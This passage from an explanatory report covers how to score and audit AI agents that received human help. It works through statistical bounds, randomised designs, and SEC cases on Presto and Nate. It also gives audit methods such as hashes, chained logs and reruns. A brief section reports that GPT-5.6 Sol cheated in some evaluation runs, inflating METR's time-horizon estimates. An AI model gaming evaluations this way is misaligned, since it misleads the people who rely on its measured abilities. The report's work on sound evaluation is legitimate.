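If the engineer had also helped the improved agent with the 18 tasks it failed, the company would drop 25 runs and report 15 successes out of 15. The agent's score would rise from 45.5% to 100%, even though its unaided work would be no better.

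The company could try to correct this by removing every helped task from both agents' results. Both agents would then be scored on the same tasks, but the result would depend on how the parent had done on the removed ones. The gain on the remaining tasks could be as small as 3 points if the parent had failed all seven of the tasks on which the improved agent had help, or as large as 28 if the parent had solved all seven alone. A reader can't tell from the two totals which case applies.

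### What the forty runs can establish

Without guessing, the company can still put limits on the improved agent's unaided success rate. The agent certainly solved 15 tasks alone and certainly failed 18. If it would have failed all seven helped tasks, its rate is 15/40, or 37.5%. If it would have solved all seven, the rate is 22/40, or 55%. With h helped successes and s unaided successes in n tasks,

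s/n ≤ unaided success rate ≤ (s + h)/n

The parent's limits are 32.5% and 35%, so the gain without help is between 37.5 − 35 = 2.5 points and 55 − 32.5 = 22.5 points. This range is wider than the spread of the three rules because each rule treats both agents' helped runs alike. But the parent's one helped run might have been a rescue while none of the improved agent's seven were, or the reverse.

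These limits apply to the forty runs as they happened and don't include the uncertainty from having only forty tasks. They also depend on every helped run having succeeded. If some had failed, the upper limit would have to count those as possible successes too, because help can make a run fail, as it did in some HAS-Bench tasks.

The choice of rule also affects statistical significance. If helped runs count as failures, the improved agent is only two tasks ahead. Even if it solved everything the parent solved plus two more tasks, which is the best case for a paired sign test, equally good agents would produce that 2 to 0 split 25% of the time, so the lead can't be significant at the 5% level. If helped runs count as successes, the lead is eight tasks, and equally good agents would produce a split at least that favourable with a probability between 0.004 and 0.12, depending on how much the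 two agents' successes overlap. A company that picked the rule after seeing the results could therefore determine whether they were significant.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make a similar choice in June 2026, when it estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in some of its runs, and METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring of the cheating to more than 270 hours under the most lenient, with a third estimate of 71 hours in between.

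The spread is much larger than in the forty-task example because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the success rate as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, there is little data to locate that point, so reclassifying a few runs can move it a long way. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are weak estimates under any rule.

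A run in which the model cheated resembles one in which it had help, because the score came from something other than the ability under test and nobody observed whether the model would otherwise have solved the task or failed. A single published figure would have hidden how much the result depended on which outcome was assumed.

### Recording progress when help begins

The accounting company can reduce the uncertainty by saving a copy of the agent's work just before the first intervention and having the sealed grader score that copy after the run. If the copy passes, the agent had already solved the task without help. If two of the seven saved copies passed, the lower limit on the improved agent's unaided rate would rise from 15/40 to 17/40, or 42.5%.

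A copy that fails can still show how much progress the agent had made. For a bug, the company might define four milestones in advance: reproducing the fault, finding its cause, writing a repair, and passing the hidden tests. An agent that had found the cause before anyone helped would get credit for two of the four. This distinguishes a run that needed help with the last step from one that had made no progress.

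However, one step may contain nearly all the difficulty, so an agent that reaches two of four milestones may not be halfway to a solution. An agent may also take a good route that skips a milestone. Partial credit should therefore be reported alongside the success rate.

Treating the first intervention as the point where observation stops, as medical researchers do when a patient leaves a study early, relies on a doubtful assumption. The standard methods for such data assume that, without the intervention, the run would have fared like similar runs that had none, but the engineer stepped in when the run seemed likely to fail.

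### Randomising access to help

The company can deal with the problem more directly by deciding at random, before each run, whether an engineer will be available. Because chance selects the runs without an engineer, they give an unbiased estimate of the unaided success rate. If an engineer has to stop a dangerous action in one of these runs, the run counts as a failure.

The company should compare runs by whether help was available, not by whether the agent received it. Otherwise the hard tasks would again end up in the helped group. It should also give the engineer the same written rules for both agents and, if possible, hide which agent is running.

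With forty tasks, two agents and both conditions, the full design takes 160 runs. The company could cut this to 80 by giving each agent help on a random 20 tasks and none on the other 20, but each unaided success rate would be estimated from 20 tasks instead of 40. For a true rate of 45%, the standard error would grow from about 8 points to 11.

Suppose the parent solves 13 tasks without an engineer and 20 with one available, while the improved agent solves 17 and 24. Self-improvement would then add four tasks with or without an engineer, and access to an engineer would add seven for either agent. The improved agent would therefore depend on help no more than its parent does, and it probably received more help in the company's first test because the engineer was watching it more closely.

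Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise help within a run. Whenever the agent reaches a point where someone could step in, such as a proposed change to a customer's order, a virtual coin toss decides whether it gets a review or continues alone. For an agent with history h, the effect of helping at that point is

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the final outcomes with and without help at that point, and E is the average over possible continuations. The definition has to specify what happens afterwards too, because a review now can change which later steps need one. Sawarni and colleagues estimate one version of the effect in which later reviews remain random and another in which there are none.

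In a simulated customer-service benchmark, the estimated effect of reviews was a higher success rate for several kinds of order handling. On another benchmark, ToolSandbox, the effect varied with the agent and the capability the task required. A company could use such estimates to decide where to use an engineer's time.

The method is less convenient for measuring unaided success. If a run has ten points where help is possible and each has a 50% chance of it, only one run in 1,024 will receive no help. Sawarni and colleagues can use the other runs to estimate the effect of a policy of helping compared with never helping, but only with further assumptions about how the effects of help depend on the agent's history. The accounting company would do better to randomise whole runs instead of individual points if it wants to find out how often its agent succeeds alone.

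### Reporting help for each task

For any test design, the company should publish one line per task and agent, giving the outcome, the number and kind of interventions, how far the agent got before the first intervention, and the minutes of human time. Help given to the parent agent matters as much as help given to the improved agent, because the gain depends on both. The company should also state its main scoring rule before the test and report the results under the other rules alongside the main result.

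Readers can then apply the rule that fits their own use. A customer who wants the agent to repair payroll software overnight, with nobody on duty, should count helped runs as failures. A customer who always has an engineer available can reasonably count them as successes, if they include the engineer's time in the cost.

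## Detecting human help that was not reported

A published count of interventions may be wrong because the people who kept it helped the agent without noticing, failed to record help properly, or concealed it. The right check depends on the cause, since a method that catches honest mistakes may be useless against someone trying to evade it.

### Unconscious cueing: Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He became world-famous in the early 1900s, and a scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test him. According to the magazine Skeptical Inquirer (2013), most of Pfungst's experiments compared questions whose answers the examiner knew with questions whose answers he did not.

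Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of one such test. The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans to add the two. Each man knew only his own number, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. If he had been able to answer half of such sums correctly, the chance of his getting 3 or fewer right would have been about two in a million.

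Pfungst repeated each test immediately with the sum known to the questioners, so that little else differed between the two conditions. He concluded that Hans had been responding to small movements that people made without realising it, so even an honest report from those people would have left the help out.

A person can still cue an agent that works through text, even though it can't see their posture. An engineer who knows where a bug is may type "continue" only when the agent has stopped too soon, or mention the faulty module when answering an ordinary question about the brief.

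### Careless records: Presto Automation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had told investors its drive-through ordering system, Presto Voice, completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). The early figures came from the supplier whose speech technology those restaurants used, and Presto had not independently verified them. Presto also claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, without knowing in detail how much human involvement the supplier's system needed.

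In September 2022, Presto began installing units with its own technology. For every order, the software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software spoke the confirmation. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Yet Presto had reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, because it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff.

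Presto's conduct fell somewhere between carelessness and deceit. Nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings, and the SEC relied on a provision that a company can violate through negligence alone. But several executives had warned colleagues that the company's terms could mislead people, and one objected that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto explained the human role in detail only after it learned of the investigation.

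The company settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted a cease-and-desist order. The D&O Diary, a legal blog, notes that the company paid no civil penalty. It had already sold its assets to a venture capital group. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the business continued as Presto Phoenix.

Presto's rate was wrong because of what the company counted, so even an accurate log would not have corrected it. If the accounting company reports interventions, it has to include those by contractors and its suppliers' staff.

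### Alleged deceit: Nate

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete the checkout at any online shop for its users. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that when an investor asked how often a person needed to get involved, the founder, Albert Saniger, gave an automation success rate of 93% to 97%. According to the complaint, people were placing virtually all the orders by hand at the time, and 16 months later an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the announcement of parallel criminal charges by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, mentions hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre.

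Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a 2022 press report that Nate handled between 60% and 100% of its transactions manually during 2021. This range is consistent with an automation rate near zero in June, since Nate added simple automated "bots" that autumn.

An employee of one investor tried the app before the investment and saw a purchase succeed. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete the investors' later orders promptly. A customer's own trial is therefore weak evidence if the company can recognise the customer and the work passes through its systems.

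These allegations have not been proven in court. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Both cases were in their early stages when the law firm Quinn Emanuel described them in *The First Real Test*, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September 2026 and a status conference set for November 5.

The first public doubts about Nate came from a news article, and Presto's disclosures followed a government investigation. Some employees at both companies already knew how much work people were doing. An auditor should therefore interview staff privately as well as examine the machines.

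### Proving that nobody changed the agent

The accounting company can use a *hash* to prove to outsiders that it froze its agent before it saw the tasks. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file almost certainly changes the string, and if the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

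The company puts the agent's prompts, notes, tools and code into an archive, publishes the archive's hash, and only then receives the forty bugs. An auditor later recomputes the hash. If it matches the published one, nobody added a hint to the archive after seeing the bugs.

A matching hash shows that the archive existed before the test, but not that the company used it. The auditor therefore has to start the runs from the archive. The hash also doesn't cover anything the agent loads while it works. If the harness fetches instructions from the company's server, an engineer can rewrite them without changing the archive. The hash doesn't cover a hosted model either, because the company doesn't have the weights to include in the archive. A company could also publish hashes of ten versions and later produce only the version that suits the tasks, so it should name a single hash for each test.

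Whoever sets the tasks can make a similar commitment by publishing a hash of the tasks and hidden tests before seeing the agent. The company can then check that nobody made the tasks harder afterwards. The hashed file should include a long random string. Otherwise, if it contained only the name of the faulty file in a program with 500 files, anyone could hash all 500 names and find the match.

### Records of what happened during the run

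Automatic logs are the best protection against careless records, especially if someone outside the company receives each entry as it happens. To make later changes visible, the logging software can combine each entry with the hash of everything before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here eₜ is entry number t, H is the hash function and hₜ is the new hash. If someone deletes or rewrites entry 57 of 200, recomputing the hashes from the log no longer gives the final hash the outside party holds.

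This protects the entries but can't show whether they were true or complete when the software wrote them. Quinn Emanuel describes a similar problem with a promotional video by the vehicle maker Nikola, which accurately recorded a prototype's movement but not its cause. According to the SEC, the prototype seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

An auditor can match each of an agent's actions to the model call that caused it. The model's provider has its own record of the calls, which the company cannot edit. If the agent ran 200 commands and only 199 of them appear in the model's replies or in the frozen harness, the auditor needs to find out who issued the other one.

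The auditor also has to check the text that went into the model. If an engineer types the name of the right file, the model will then issue the command to open it, so every action will still match a command from the model. The evidence of help is text in the model's input that didn't come from the brief, a tool or the frozen harness.

Matching fails when a person works behind a tool. Suppose an agent has a tool called "enter order" that secretly sends the job to a worker, as Presto's software sent text to its workers. Each order would have a matching model call, even though a person did the work. The auditor therefore has to find out what each tool does, including tools that a supplier runs.

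Access records for the machine and its accounts show when people logged in, so they could reveal an engineer who connected and corrected a file without reporting it. They would not identify an engineer who used the agent's own password or posted the answer on a web page that the agent was about to read. The company can reduce these risks by issuing new passwords just before the test, suspending staff access, and restricting the network.

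Response times can reveal human help because people do many jobs more slowly than software. Saniger allegedly told an investor that Nate processed an order in 10 seconds on average, and the SEC says manual processing would have taken substantially longer. Timing some orders might have exposed the difference, though an app can display a confirmation before anyone has placed the order. A long pause could also come from an overloaded server rather than a person.

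Unreported help may also show up as better results during working hours. Suppose the accounting company starts 20 runs during its engineers' working day and 20 at night, assigning the tasks at random. The agent solves 16 by day and 8 by night. If the time of day made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the day runs would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. The company would then need to check whether its engineers or some daily change in the servers caused the gap. This method misses help from staff who work around the clock. For example, workers in the Philippines could cover New York's night during their own day.

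If all these records show nothing unusual, how much should that reassure the auditor? Let q be the auditor's initial estimate of the chance that someone gave hidden help, and c the chance that the records would reveal it. Assuming the records never raise a false alarm, the chance of hidden help after a clean result is

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

Suppose q is 20%. If the records would reveal 90% of the help that an honest but careless team gives, a clean result reduces the chance of unreported help to 2.4%. For someone who knows how to avoid the records, c might be only 10%, and a clean result reduces the chance only to 18%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why a clean log is much better evidence against carelessness than against deceit. Even a perfect log rules out only help given through the channels it covers.

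### Blinding the staff and disclosing every run

Pfungst's whispered sums worked because neither man knew the total, so neither could give it away. The accounting company can likewise keep the engineer who looks after the runs from knowing where the bugs are or which agent is running. The people who wrote the bugs should have no contact with that engineer or the agent until the test is over.

This removes most unconscious cues about the answer, but people can still help without knowing it. A competent engineer can find and fix a bug, and Nate's workers could buy a pair of shoes. The company's staff should therefore also be unable to recognise a test. An outside examiner testing an online service should use ordinary accounts that the company can't connect with the examiner, and submit test jobs among normal work.

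None of these measures would reveal that the company had discarded bad results. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60%. It has about a 5% chance of solving at least 16 tasks (80%) in a batch of 20. If the company runs ten batches and publishes only the best, it has a 41% chance of being able to report at least 80% success, even though every run was unaided.

To prevent this, the company can register each run with an outside party before it starts and publish the outcome of every registered run, including those that crash. The auditor can then compare the disclosed runs' token use with the model provider's bill. If the disclosed runs used 60 million tokens and the bill covers 300 million, the company has to account for the other 240 million, which may have gone to ordinary development work. This check fails if the company paid for the discarded runs through another account or ran the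 model on its own computers.

### The independent rerun

The strongest check is for an outside group to run the frozen agent on its own machines. The group checks the agent's hash, then gives the agent new tasks comparable to the original ones. Nobody from the company takes part, and the agent can connect only to the model's provider. Because people have no opportunity to help in these runs, the group doesn't have to discover how they might have helped in the original ones.

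Suppose the company claims an 80% success rate, and the agent solves only 10 of 20 tasks in the rerun. If the true rate were 80%, the probability of 10 or fewer successes would be

P(X ≤ 10) = Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0026

or about 0.3%. The table gives the probability of such a result for other true rates, along with the probability of 12 or fewer successes, which would be a reasonable threshold for doubting the claim at the 5% level.

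| True unaided success rate | 10 or fewer of 20 | 12 or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 22.8% |
| 60% | 24.5% | 58.4% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 86.8% |

Twenty tasks are enough to detect that an agent relied heavily on human help, but not that it received a small amount. An agent that solves 70% of tasks on its own would pass the threshold about 77% of the time.

The calculation also treats the claimed 80% as exact. If the company based it on 32 successes in 40 tasks, luck might have raised the figure. A comparison that allows for chance in both sets of runs gives a probability of about 1.9% for a shortfall at least this large, which is still fairly strong evidence that something differed between the two tests.

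The low score could have causes other than human help. The outside group may have installed an older software package or set a shorter time limit. The provider may have changed the model, or the new bugs may have been harder despite efforts to match them to the originals. The agent may also have known some of the original answers. Even without these differences, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would occasionally score this low by chance.

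Running the parent agent in the same way helps narrow the possible explanations. If its success rate also falls sharply, the most likely explanation is the new setup or harder tasks, although people might have helped both agents in the original test. The group can also run both agents on the original tasks to check whether the new tasks caused the drop.

The outside group can test for unreported help more directly by randomising whether the company's engineers are present, in the same way that access to help is randomised. If the agent does much better when the engineers are there, the group could watch them to find out what they do. But staff who know they are under suspicion may stop helping, so finding no difference would not show that the earlier runs were free of unreported help.

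A successful rerun doesn't prove that the original runs were unaided either, but most buyers will care less about this because the agent has now done comparable work without the company's staff. Buyers should be more concerned if the company insists on hosting the agent, because its employees could then step in during the rerun, as Nate's workers allegedly did for investors' orders.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

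Publishing a hash takes almost no time or money, while a rerun can take as much of both as the original test. AIDE² had a $5 limit for many of its outside tasks, so 20 runs at that limit would cost at most $100 in model use, plus staff time for setup. Repeating the copper–zinc study 20 times would take about 19,400 GPU-hours. For projects that long, only one rerun, or a rerun of selected stages, may be practical.

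Rerunning the finished agent also can't show whether people helped during its self-improvement. To test that, the outside group has to repeat the self-improvement loop, which cost an estimated $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The repeated loop will probably produce a different agent, so the group can only compare the size of the gains.

Detailed logs create privacy problems because they can contain customers' payroll data and a minute-by-minute account of employees' work. The accounting company can avoid most of these problems by using invented payroll data on a machine reserved for the test and recording only what happens on that machine. It should also tell its staff what the logs include and when the auditor will delete them.

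Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep an agent's prompts and code secret, because a competitor could copy them. An auditor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement, and the published hash gives competitors no practical way to recover them. But this doesn't justify hiding how often people help the agent, since a company can publish that number without revealing how the agent works. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed Nate's automation rate and falsely told employees that the data was a trade secret.
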